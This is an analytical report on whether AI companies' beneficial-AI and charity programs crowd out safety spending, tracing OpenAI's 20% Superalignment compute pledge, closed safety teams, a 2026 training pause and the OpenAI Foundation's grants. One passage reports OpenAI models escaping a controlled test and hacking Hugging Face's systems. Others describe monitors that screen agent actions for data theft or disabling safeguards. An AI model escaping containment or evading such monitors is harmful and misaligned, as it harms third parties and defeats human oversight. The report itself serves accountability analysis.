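# Do corporate beneficial-AI programs complement or displace spending on risk reduction?

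## What complementing and displacing would mean

Companies that build artificial intelligence run programs that apply it to health, science, education and charity, and they also pay for work meant to make AI less dangerous. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does both, partly through its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also does both, as do Microsoft, Google and Meta in differing proportions. It is much less clear how the two kinds of spending affect each other. A company that pays for vaccine research may also tend to take risk seriously, or the research may use up money, people and goodwill that would otherwise have gone into reducing risk.

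Two kinds of spending are complements if more of one causes more of the other. If more of one causes less of the other, the first displaces the second, and economists call them substitutes. Two budgets can rise in the same year for unrelated reasons, so a joint rise doesn't show that they are complements. Companies disclose some of their budgets but rarely the reasons behind them.

### The two kinds of spending

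A beneficial-AI program is spending by a company or its foundation to apply AI to social ends. Some cases clearly fit. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor, the chair of the Foundation's board, lists work on Alzheimer's disease and on open health datasets. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records $40.5 million in grants to 208 American community organizations in December 2025, then a further $9.5 million, with another $50 million committed for 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives more technical examples. For example, the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to write its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, which used to take up to a day.

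Beneficial-AI work is popularly called "AI for good", a loosely defined term. Paradkar (2026), in *Is “AI for Good” Overused?*, compares a Chinese governance framework, which ties the phrase to national sovereignty and social stability, with European law, which ties it to individual rights. Paradkar worries that an organization can stretch the term to promote its own technology. It is therefore safer to classify spending by what it funds than by what the company calls it.

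Safety spending is money, staff time and computing used to reduce harm from AI systems. It covers safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not, and operational safeguards, the ongoing work of protecting systems already in use, such as misuse filters, monitoring and tests before release. One example of an operational safeguard is Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, one system checks each action before the agent takes it. In August 2026 it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system scans the records afterwards and flags some 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

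Capability research, the work of making AI systems more powerful, belongs to neither kind. It is hard to separate from safety research, and in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the boundaries are too fuzzy for an exact classification. The line between safety research and safeguards also matters. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give a sample disclosure with invented figures, in which a company spends 4% of its computing on misuse monitors and 4% on research that does not advance capabilities. Leaving out the monitors would reduce the reported total from 8% to 4%.

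Some projects could fall into either category. An AI tool for vaccine design is a beneficial-AI program, because the disease it fights is not a harm from AI. But Zaremba, who leads the OpenAI Foundation's work on risk, observes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that tools for speeding up biological research could also make it easier to create pathogens. A filter that keeps people from using the vaccine tool this way is an operational safeguard, so one project can produce two entries in the accounts.

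Biosecurity grants are harder to classify. The Foundation makes them under the heading of AI resilience, its name for work on society's defences against risks from AI. Zaremba's list of what biosecurity needs includes outbreak detection, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, which would normally include vaccines. Taylor says the work targets both natural outbreaks and ones that AI enables. So a vaccine laboratory might plausibly apply to either the Foundation's disease program or its resilience program for much the same work. A grant counts as safety spending if its purpose is to reduce harm that AI could do. It should still have a line of its own, because better air filters protect people from a misused model without changing the model. A foundation could raise such grants while the company beneath it cut its safety research, and a single total would not show the cut.

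Studies of AI's effect on jobs are the hardest to classify as either beneficial-AI or risk-reduction spending. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports on one that a company produced itself. Job losses would be a harm from AI, but they would result from systems working well, and a study measures the harm without reducing it. The Foundation's own filing doesn't settle where this work belongs. Zaremba places economic effects within the broader resilience agenda but adds in a footnote that the Foundation runs them as a separate program. Leaving such studies out of both totals, and saying so, distorts the comparison least.

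Companies also categorize the same activity differently. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, counts defenders' use of Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws as one of AI's benefits. The OpenAI Foundation puts help for cyberdefenders under resilience. Comparing the two organizations by their own categories would make their priorities look different, even though the difference may only be in labeling.

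### Money, staff and attention

A beneficial-AI program could take three different things away from safety work, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

Beneficial-AI programs and risk reduction could most obviously compete for money, much of which an AI company spends on compute, the computing capacity used to train, run and study models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model in which capability research, safety research and customers compete for the same chips. This assumption looks reasonable, because a 2026 Anthropic filing that Gan quotes describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. The model has no separate category for charity, but free access for a hospital would use chips that serve customers, and training a special model for protein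 design would use chips meant for research. Gan's reference case gives 50% of compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, so safety research has much larger competitors for chips than any charitable program.

Staff are also scarce, and a company can buy more chips sooner than it can train more experienced researchers. People move between these activities. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, went to the Foundation to run AI resilience, and Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice president of global impact, went there to help charities use AI. Neither move shows that safety research lost anyone. People who manage grants to community groups would seldom otherwise have been looking for deception in language models. The overlap is probably greatest among engineers and senior managers, because both kinds of work require their time.

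Public attention is limited, although it does not appear in any budget. Legislators, journalists and a company's own employees can press only so many demands at once, and a company that faces less pressure over risk may spend less on reducing it. Attention laundering is the charge that good works improve a company's image and so weaken demands that it reduce risk. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argued that talk of "safety" could also make harmful AI, such as discriminatory insurance pricing, look acceptable and crowd out an older concern with social good. On that view, safety spending could be a form of attention laundering too. Both charges can be true, even of the same company.

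### How one kind of spending could crowd out the other

The simplest way for beneficial programs to displace risk reduction is through a shared budget. Taylor expected the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the year after its 2026 update, across disease, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. If that sum is fixed, money spent on Alzheimer's research is unavailable for AI resilience. If the sum can grow when good proposals arrive, funding one need not reduce funding for the other. The Foundation's budget is also separate from the one that pays OpenAI's own safety researchers, so displacement inside the Foundation would be weak evidence about displacement inside the company.

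The same reasoning applies to shared staff, but with hours instead of dollars. If the program takes someone the company cannot replace quickly, the effect can be larger than one would expect from that person's salary.

Good works can also insure a firm's reputation. Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, made an early version of this argument, that giving earns a firm "moral capital" among communities and others it deals with, which protects shareholders when something goes wrong. In BYU News' *Corporate philanthropy adds shareholder wealth says BYU study*, Godfrey says that the share price recovers sooner, fines are smaller and boycotts may be shorter. Displacement requires the further step that, as with ordinary insurance, a firm that expects an accident to cost it less has less reason to pay for prevention. A single program could both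 soften the punishment after a harm and, through attention laundering, weaken the demand for risk reduction beforehand.

Luo, Kaul and Seo, in *Winning Us with Trifles*, found that American oil companies that gave more to charity went on to have more spills, but this correlation is easy to misread. Giving may have made the companies careless, or those at greatest risk of spills may have given the most to protect their reputations, which is what "adverse selection" in the paper's subtitle means. Companies may also give for reasons other than reputation. Liang and Vansteenkiste (2025), in *Disaster Relief, Inc*, weigh the reputational motive against the possibility that managers are indulging themselves with shareholders' money.

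Moral licensing affects people inside the company, rather than outsiders as insurance does. Someone who has done a good deed feels entitled to a lapse. The closest argument about an AI company is in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026), where the technology analyst Ben Thompson holds that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favour its business aggressively. In his argument, the good deed is the safety work itself, and it excuses commercial ambition. That a malaria program could excuse a thin safety budget in the same way is a separate claim, which Thompson's essay supports only by analogy.

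### How one could bring more of the other

Leaders who care about both benefits and risks will tend to fund both. Taylor describes these as the "two dimensions" of the Foundation's work. Of the five pillars in Anthropic's benefit report, the first two are safety problems and safety law, and the last two are human flourishing and shared benefits. Leaders' concern for both is the most natural reason to expect the two kinds of spending to go together, but this is not strictly complementarity, because the leaders' convictions cause both budgets. On this account, cancelling the health program would not change the safety budget.

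The health program complements safety work only if it contributes something to safety. It might build administrative capacity that safety work can also use. The Foundation has hired a chief financial officer and a director of operations, who presumably serve both the disease grants and the resilience grants. The program might also attract employees who then press for caution, though that is a guess.

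Deployment is the more concrete route. When nurses in a rural clinic use a model, questions and misunderstandings arise that laboratory tests did not cover, and the model's mistakes show the developer what to fix. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that studies how people use Claude and interviews them. Anthropic uses the findings to change the model's behaviour and create new evaluations. The team studies use in general, so the example supports the mechanism but does not show that charitable deployments in particular contribute to it. Paying customers also expose faults, and there are far more of them.

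Deployment can also raise safety spending by creating new dangers. If a company releases a powerful biology tool to speed up cures, it will need filters and monitors against misuse. Because the program increases safety spending, the two are complements by the definition above. But the extra safeguards may only offset the danger the program created, so overall risk may not fall.

### An invented example

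Suppose a company's accounts looked like this in two different years. The figures are made up and could be in any unit of money. The research total includes spending on safety.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---:|---:|
| All research spending | 100 | 400 |
| Safety spending within it | 5 | 10 |
| Safety's share of research | 5% | 2.5% |
| Beneficial-AI programs, outside research | 1 | 20 |

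The company can announce that it has doubled its safety spending, and a critic can reply that safety's share has halved. Both are right, because the company is describing the level, the absolute amount spent on safety, and the critic is describing the share, which is that amount divided by a stated total.

Whether the amount or the share matters more depends on what one thinks safety work is like. If it consists of a roughly fixed list of problems, 10 produces more progress than 5 whatever else the company does. If each more powerful model brings new dangers, safety work has to keep pace with capability research, and the share matters more. Gan builds the second view into the model by making safety learning depend on the share of compute rather than the amount. Gan also notes that a constant share can hide growth in the amount. With compute doubling every six months, a constant 5% provides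 twice as much compute after half a year.

A share also depends on its denominator. In Gan's reference case, safety research takes 5% of all compute, or 9% of research compute (5 divided by 55), which excludes compute used to serve customers. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it allocates compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety took about 6% of research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20. That figure is not comparable to Gan's 5%, which is a share of all compute, and it does not mean that safety is 6% of Anthropic's effort. Anthropic cautioned, 凤凰网 reports, that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so a share of compute is a poor measure of the overall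 effort.

In the bottom row of the table, beneficial-AI programs and safety spending rose together, which has at least three possible explanations. Revenue growth may have raised all spending. The programs may have exposed faults, and safety spending rose from 5 to 10 in response. Or safety spending might have risen to 20 without the programs, which held it down to 10. The table can't show which explanation is right, because that depends on what safety spending would have been without the programs. A company therefore couldn't use this row to prove that the two support each other.

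### The size limit

A program can take no more money from the safety budget than the program itself costs. If a company spends $1 million on a literacy charity and its safety budget is $10 million short of where it should be, the charity's spending can account for at most a tenth of the shortfall.

In the invented example the limit is less helpful. Keeping safety at 5% of research would have taken 20, so safety is 10 short of that standard. The programs grew by 19, which could account for the whole shortfall, but only if the company would otherwise have spent more than half of that money on safety. If it had instead divided the 19 the way it divides the rest of its research budget, safety would have received 2.5% of it, or a little under half a unit. Research other than safety rose from 95 to 390, so that is probably the first place to look for the missing 10.

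Actual spending figures suggest looking for causes in the same order. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. The $50 million that the Foundation committed to its community fund for that year is 0.1% of that. Even the Foundation's $1 billion for all its programs, including resilience, is only 2%, and that money belongs to a different organization. Neither amount is large enough to explain a gap of several billion dollars in safety spending, if there were one.

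This calculation has to use what a program actually costs the company. Companies often value in-kind donations, which are gifts of products or services such as cloud credits, at list price. Credits with a list price of $10 million may cost the company far less to provide, in which case they could have displaced far less spending. The cost also includes staff time and the value of the other work that scarce employees would have done.

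A program can displace more than its own cost if it improves the company's reputation. For example, if a $1 million program leads a legislature to drop a rule that would have forced the company to spend another $10 million on safety, the program has displaced ten times its cost. The reputational argument is therefore worth considering even when the program is tiny. It also requires more proof. Someone who makes it has to show that the program improved the company's image, that the better image weakened a demand on the company, and that the demand would otherwise have raised safety spending.

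### Evidence that would decide the matter

The most accessible evidence is one company's record before and after a change, such as a new program, a closed team, or a promise about compute. The before and after figures have to use the same denominator. The order of events can be enough to rule out a claim, since a program that began a year after a safety team closed did not take that team's budget. But it is rarely enough to prove one, because AI companies have grown so fast that almost every line in their accounts changes from year to year anyway.

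Better evidence would come from tracking where the staff and compute go when a company cuts a safety team. If they go to a health program, that is very direct evidence of displacement. If they go to training the next model, capability research, rather than the beneficial program, has displaced safety work. If they go to other safety teams, the cut may be a reorganization with no loss of safety work. Outsiders can sometimes trace the staff through announcements and job changes, but they can trace the compute only if the company discloses how it was reassigned.

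A comparison company can help estimate what the first firm would have spent on safety without its beneficial-AI programs. Suppose a second firm's research also grew from 100 to 400, but it ran no such programs. If its safety spending also rose from 5 to 10, the first firm's programs probably displaced nothing. If it rose from 5 to 20, the difference of 10 would be preliminary evidence of displacement. If it stayed at 5, that would be preliminary evidence of complementarity. Neither result would settle the question, because there are few such companies, they copy one another and hire each other's staff, and a firm may start beneficial-AI programs just when it expects trouble.

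If beneficial-AI programs displace risk reduction by improving a company's reputation, the best evidence would be a case where a regulator, legislator or large customer softened a demand about risk and cited the programs as a reason. The company's budgets would be unlikely to show this.

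## OpenAI's safety pledge and the teams it closed

OpenAI's history allows a before-and-after comparison because the company made a quantified pledge to safety research in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years. It closed the team within a year, and by early 2026 it had closed two more teams with related duties.

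### What the 20% was a share of

OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had secured by July 5, 2023, which excluded any chips it bought or rented later. The compute was for making superintelligent systems follow human intent, and OpenAI described this effort as additional to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and disinformation. The pledge did not reserve all of the compute for the Superalignment team. OpenAI called that team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

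A shorter version of the pledge spread at once. That same month, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told its newsletter readers that the new team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". That would have been a far bigger promise than the actual pledge, because OpenAI was about to grow very fast.

The announcement did not specify how much computing power OpenAI had secured. The nearest public figures are for the electrical power that its computing uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* gives 1.9 for 2025. As an illustration, if OpenAI had secured 0.2 gigawatts by July 2023, the pledge would amount to a constant 0.04 gigawatts if it meant giving a fifth of those chips to alignment for all four years. It would amount to 0.01 gigawatts if it meant a fifth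 in total, spread evenly at 5% a year.

| | OpenAI's capacity | 0.04 GW as a share of it | 0.01 GW as a share of it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| End of 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% | 5% |
| End of 2024 | 0.6 GW | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 2.1% | 0.5% |

If OpenAI had run the same safety chips in all three years, their share would still have fallen by about 90%. Keeping the share at 20% in 2025 would have required 0.38 gigawatts, more than nine times the original level.

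The 0.2 gigawatts is probably too low, since a company can secure chips by contract well before it switches them on. If the true stock was twice as large, every percentage in the table would double, and the more generous reading would still come to only about 4% in 2025. Power is also a rough measure of compute, because newer chips do more calculation for the same electricity. The 2023 chips' share of actual computing would therefore have fallen faster than the table shows.

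By April 2026, OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). The same promise made that month would have committed 2 gigawatts, a fifth of the compute secured. Because the pledge runs until July 2027 with no published schedule, waiting lets OpenAI keep it with a smaller share of its growing compute. On the more generous reading, the pledge totals 0.16 gigawatt-years (0.04 gigawatts for four years). A 10-gigawatt fleet, once running, would supply that in about six days, but compute delivered so late would not be equivalent for researchers who needed it in 2023.

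### The refused requests and the end of Superalignment

The Superalignment team needed the promised computing power in 2023. Six people familiar with its work said it never received close to a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 stock (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. The sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's flex requests, even though its total was far below the promised level. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

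One of these sources also said a breach was hard to prove because OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last method, the company could refuse requests throughout 2024 and still meet the pledge by 2027. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

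Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work, which left the team without anyone senior enough to argue for its chips. One source said the shortage went back to the team's beginning. If that is right, the boardroom fight may have made the shortage worse but did not cause it, and OpenAI may never have budgeted for the pledge.

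Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research efforts. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April, said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Nobody has published how many did so, or what the rest went on to do.

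Others left the company altogether. Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. By August 2024, he said, about 16 remained. His estimate covers a different group from the 25 people on the disbanded team, so one figure should not be subtracted from the other. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" rather than a planned cut. Unless OpenAI replaced them, resignations would reduce the amount of safety research about as much as dismissals. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record but did not give its own count.

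Where the compute went is less clear. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which suggests it went to product work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied by describing an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. In this report's terms, that would be a shift from safety research towards operational safeguards, and some of the compute may have been reassigned accordingly. It is equally plausible that the compute went to training the next model. OpenAI has not published the quarterly allocations that would show how it was used.

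Nobody in Kahn's or Goldman's account blames a health or charity program. The largest such program, the OpenAI Foundation's big round of community grants, could not have been the cause because it came in December 2025, some 19 months after the team closed. Smaller programs inside the company could have used chips in 2023 and 2024, but no one has suggested that they used enough to matter.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

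The next team to close, AGI Readiness, advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world could handle much more powerful AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he gave no headcount but wrote that the economists, until recently a sub-team, would move under OpenAI's new chief economist and everyone else would go to various other teams. Some projects would pass to a new team called Mission Alignment.

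Because studies of AI's economic effects belong in neither total, the economists' move changes neither safety spending nor beneficial-AI spending. The rest of the team did policy work that bears on safety, and its earlier achievements included starting OpenAI's program of outside testers who try to make models misbehave. Whether that work continued depends on what people did in their new jobs. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, gave one answer under oath in May 2026, as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported Campbell's testimony that the company offered the staff a chance to find other jobs internally, but that Campbell saw none that focused on the same work, and left. (The newspaper's account also puts the end of Superalignment in late 2024, which conflicts with the reports from that May.)

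Campbell's testimony shows how a company can lose safety work in a reorganization without dismissing anyone, though it is one person's experience, told on behalf of a party suing the company. Brundage's account is more favorable to OpenAI. He wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, but wrote that he was excited to see OpenAI increase its investment in safety culture. Neither of them describes the team's work as having lost out to charitable projects. Brundage even suggests that such projects could help with risk. Useful applications might give rival developers a clearer sense of shared interests, making them less inclined to cut corners on safety, and might make society better able to withstand misuse. That is an argument for complementarity, though it concerns the whole industry and not one company's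 budget.

The Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months. Altman announced it in September 2024 with Joshua Achiam as its leader. OpenAI closed it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", a role that involves studying how the world will change in response to AI.

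The closure of Mission Alignment is poor evidence of a cut in technical safety research. In AI research, "alignment" usually means making systems behave as intended, but this team's seven employees promoted OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, which is mostly communication and company culture work. The closure matters more for the projects that Brundage had handed over, which now needed a new team for the second time. Platformer does not say which teams the seven employees joined, and OpenAI has not published what happened to the projects.

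This was the only one of the three closures to follow the Foundation's December 2025 grants, so the timing does not rule out a connection, but there is no sign of one. Platformer reports that staff moved to other teams at OpenAI, and seven salaries are a tiny share of the company's costs.

### Whether the work carried on elsewhere

OpenAI holds that safety work belongs to the whole company. In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was giving. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that it would. Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported.

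This changed what would count toward the 2023 promise, though Altman presented it as a restatement. The original text supports letting other teams use the compute, but not counting all safety efforts, because OpenAI had said in 2023 that its work on current models was additional. Under Altman's version, misuse filters and tests before release could count toward the 20%, so OpenAI could meet the target with less research on superintelligence, or none. Altman also left out that the 20% applied to compute already secured, a limit that Kwon had kept in the letter. The senators had asked what steps OpenAI was taking to reach 20%, and NDTV's report of the reply describes none.

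OpenAI's later activity supports part of its account, because it indicates that the company kept working on alignment. When Mission Alignment closed, a separate Alignment team was advertising jobs and publishing a research blog, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. One advertisement described research on getting AI to follow human intent even in "adversarial or high-stakes" situations, which is close to Superalignment's original goal. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was applying alignment techniques at more stages of training and expanding its tests.

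The jobs and papers do not show how much of the work survived. A job advertisement shows that a team exists and is hiring, but not whether it has 10 people or 100, and a team can keep a blog busy with little compute. Individual moves are just as hard to interpret. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reported that Lilian Weng, once OpenAI's vice-president for AI safety, rejoined in July 2026 to work on "recursive self-improvement research". Research on AI systems that improve AI systems sounds like capability research, though someone with Weng's background might well spend part of the time on its dangers. The claim that OpenAI spread its safety staff around the company is believable. Only OpenAI's word supports the claim about compute, and six of Kahn's sources contradict it for the first year.

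### The 2026 pause and a different 20%

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the hack, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability under the company's safety rules. On August 18 it announced that it had slowed model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial, error and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

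The two-week pause in AI training was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. But safety work displaced some capability research during those weeks, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it began moving research onto more secure systems. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify either.

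OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Simple detectors now check a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft or an attempt to disable safeguards. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

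OpenAI says its safety monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference is the running of a model to produce output, and reinforcement learning needs a great deal of it because the model has to make many attempts at each task. For models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, the monitoring covers reinforcement learning and tests in which models use tools. It also covers any use of Astra with tools. Some press accounts are less precise. Forlini describes an additional 20% burden on "aspects of training", which could suggest a fifth of the whole training bill. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, is closer to OpenAI's wording and says the overhead applies to what the system covers. Constantin adds that OpenAI will not bill customers for it.

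Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of compute and monitors inference that uses 10 of them. At a 20% overhead, the monitoring uses 2 units, or 2% of the total. If the monitored inference grows to 30 units, the monitoring uses 6. OpenAI has not published how much inference it monitors, and it says the overhead varies a lot by type of work, so outsiders cannot convert the 20% into a share of its total compute.

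The monitoring therefore does not show that OpenAI has delivered the fifth it promised in 2023. The pledge was for research on controlling superintelligence, while the monitoring is an operational safeguard. The pledge was also a share of a fixed stock, so it becomes a smaller part of the fleet as the fleet grows. The monitoring overhead grows with the activity it covers, so the two have to be compared in absolute amounts. If OpenAI monitored a tenth of a 1.9-gigawatt fleet, the overhead would be 0.038 gigawatts, almost the same as the 0.04 in the earlier example. OpenAI could perhaps count that towards its promise under Altman's 2024 wording, but it could count little or none of it under the July 2023 wording.

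The two kinds of spending also rose together in the summer of 2026. A few weeks before announcing the pause, OpenAI launched a program to give 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced models until the end of 2027, Transformer reported. OpenAI attributes the extra monitoring to the hack, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its research. There is no reason to think it would have monitored less without the academic program, although the spending totals alone could suggest that the program led to the safeguards.

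### Grants to outside researchers

OpenAI the company, as distinct from its Foundation, also funds outside safety research. Müller and Spielkamp note in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that the company has offered grants since 2023 for technical work on the safety of superhuman AI. More recently, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created for independent alignment research.

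The $7.5 million grant would pay 15 researchers for a year if each cost $500,000, which is only an assumption and probably low for a leading AI company. Kokotajlo counted about 14 departures among OpenAI's AGI safety staff in 2024. So the grant could roughly replace their labour for one year if the fund found equally experienced people who would not otherwise have done such work.

OpenAI's $7.5 million grant could not replace the compute that its Superalignment team had asked for. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $7.5 million about every 80 minutes. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that it had used between $4 million and $15 million of compute to investigate the Hugging Face hack alone. When it announced the grant, OpenAI itself argued that companies like it are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of compute,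 because independent researchers often cannot. Superalignment had requested chips for that kind of research.

Outside researchers have some advantages over an internal team, since OpenAI cannot reassign them and they can pursue ideas that don't fit the company's plans. Müller and Spielkamp, of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argue, much as Deepak P. did, that safety research lets AI companies look responsible while avoiding accountability for more immediate harms. They offer no evidence that OpenAI's grants weakened any particular demand on the company. A simpler objection is that OpenAI gave no figure for its internal safety research with either the grant or the earlier program, so there is no way to check whether the outside money added to that research or replaced some of it.

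## The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The $7.5 million that OpenAI gave to outside alignment research is small compared with the roughly $1 billion in grants that its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, approved during 2026. Those grants were for disease research and community groups as well as for reducing risks from AI. Since one board decides on all of them, displacement should be easier to see in the Foundation's grants than inside the company.

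### Where the Foundation's money comes from

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and set up a for-profit business in 2019. That year, the nonprofit's expenses fell to $3.3 million, from $51 million in 2018 (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). In 2024, the nonprofit made 22 grants worth $7.6 million and had $14.7 million in assets, according to *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*, a page on Grantable, a site that compiles charities' tax data.

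In a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The Foundation kept control of the business and held shares then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more if the company reaches a valuation milestone, according to Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). By the end of 2025 the holding was worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The total comes from a tax filing that *The New York Times* obtained, and it makes the Foundation the largest American charity by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

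The Foundation can fund grants only by selling its OpenAI shares, borrowing against them or receiving cash from someone, and the value of those shares rises and falls with OpenAI's business. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor whom Beaty consulted, cautioned that tax forms are a poor guide to whether OpenAI is fulfilling its charitable mission, because whether its products serve humanity matters as much as the money.

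The Foundation describes itself as a separate nonprofit corporation that operates independently of the company. That is legally true, but their leadership overlaps. Taylor chairs both boards, and a committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and that committee.

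### Promised, approved and paid

The Foundation's largest pledge is $25 billion for health and AI resilience, made in October 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that December that the Foundation had set no timetable. In March 2026, the Foundation promised at least $1 billion over a year, part of which Taylor counts toward the $25 billion.

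The Foundation's actual grants in 2025 came to about $41 million. Nearly all of that was a $40.5 million round of community grants in December, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described as OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment up to then. The Foundation could therefore have spent at most the small remainder on AI risk that year.

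The $41 million was about 0.025% of the Foundation's year-end assets. American law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on the Foundation's $167 billion. That rule probably doesn't apply to the Foundation, since it filed its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* on the form for charities other than private foundations. The comparison is also a little unfair for 2025 because the Foundation had held its new shares for only two months.

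Grants came much faster in 2026. 凤凰网 reported that in the eight months to early December, the Foundation approved $1 billion in commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars of it. If approving a grant counts as "investing", the Foundation met its March promise about four months early, but if only payment counts, it had not yet met it. At $1 billion every eight months, the $25 billion would take almost 17 years. The actual time would be longer, because grants for jobs and community groups don't count toward the $25 billion.

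In September 2026 OpenAI the company, not the Foundation, promised another $1 billion to help protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI pledges US$1bn to protect critical infrastructure with frontier AI capabilities* (2026). The pledge covers training, technical support and subsidized access to OpenAI's models, so part of it is an in-kind donation. Adding it to the Foundation's figure would mix two organizations and two ways of valuing a gift.

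### What the grants are for

The Foundation has announced a little over half of what it has approved. The table sorts the announcements by purpose and includes the December 2025 round.

| Purpose | Amount announced | Share of the total | What the amount covers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Health | $100 million | 17% | First grants in life sciences, April 2026 |
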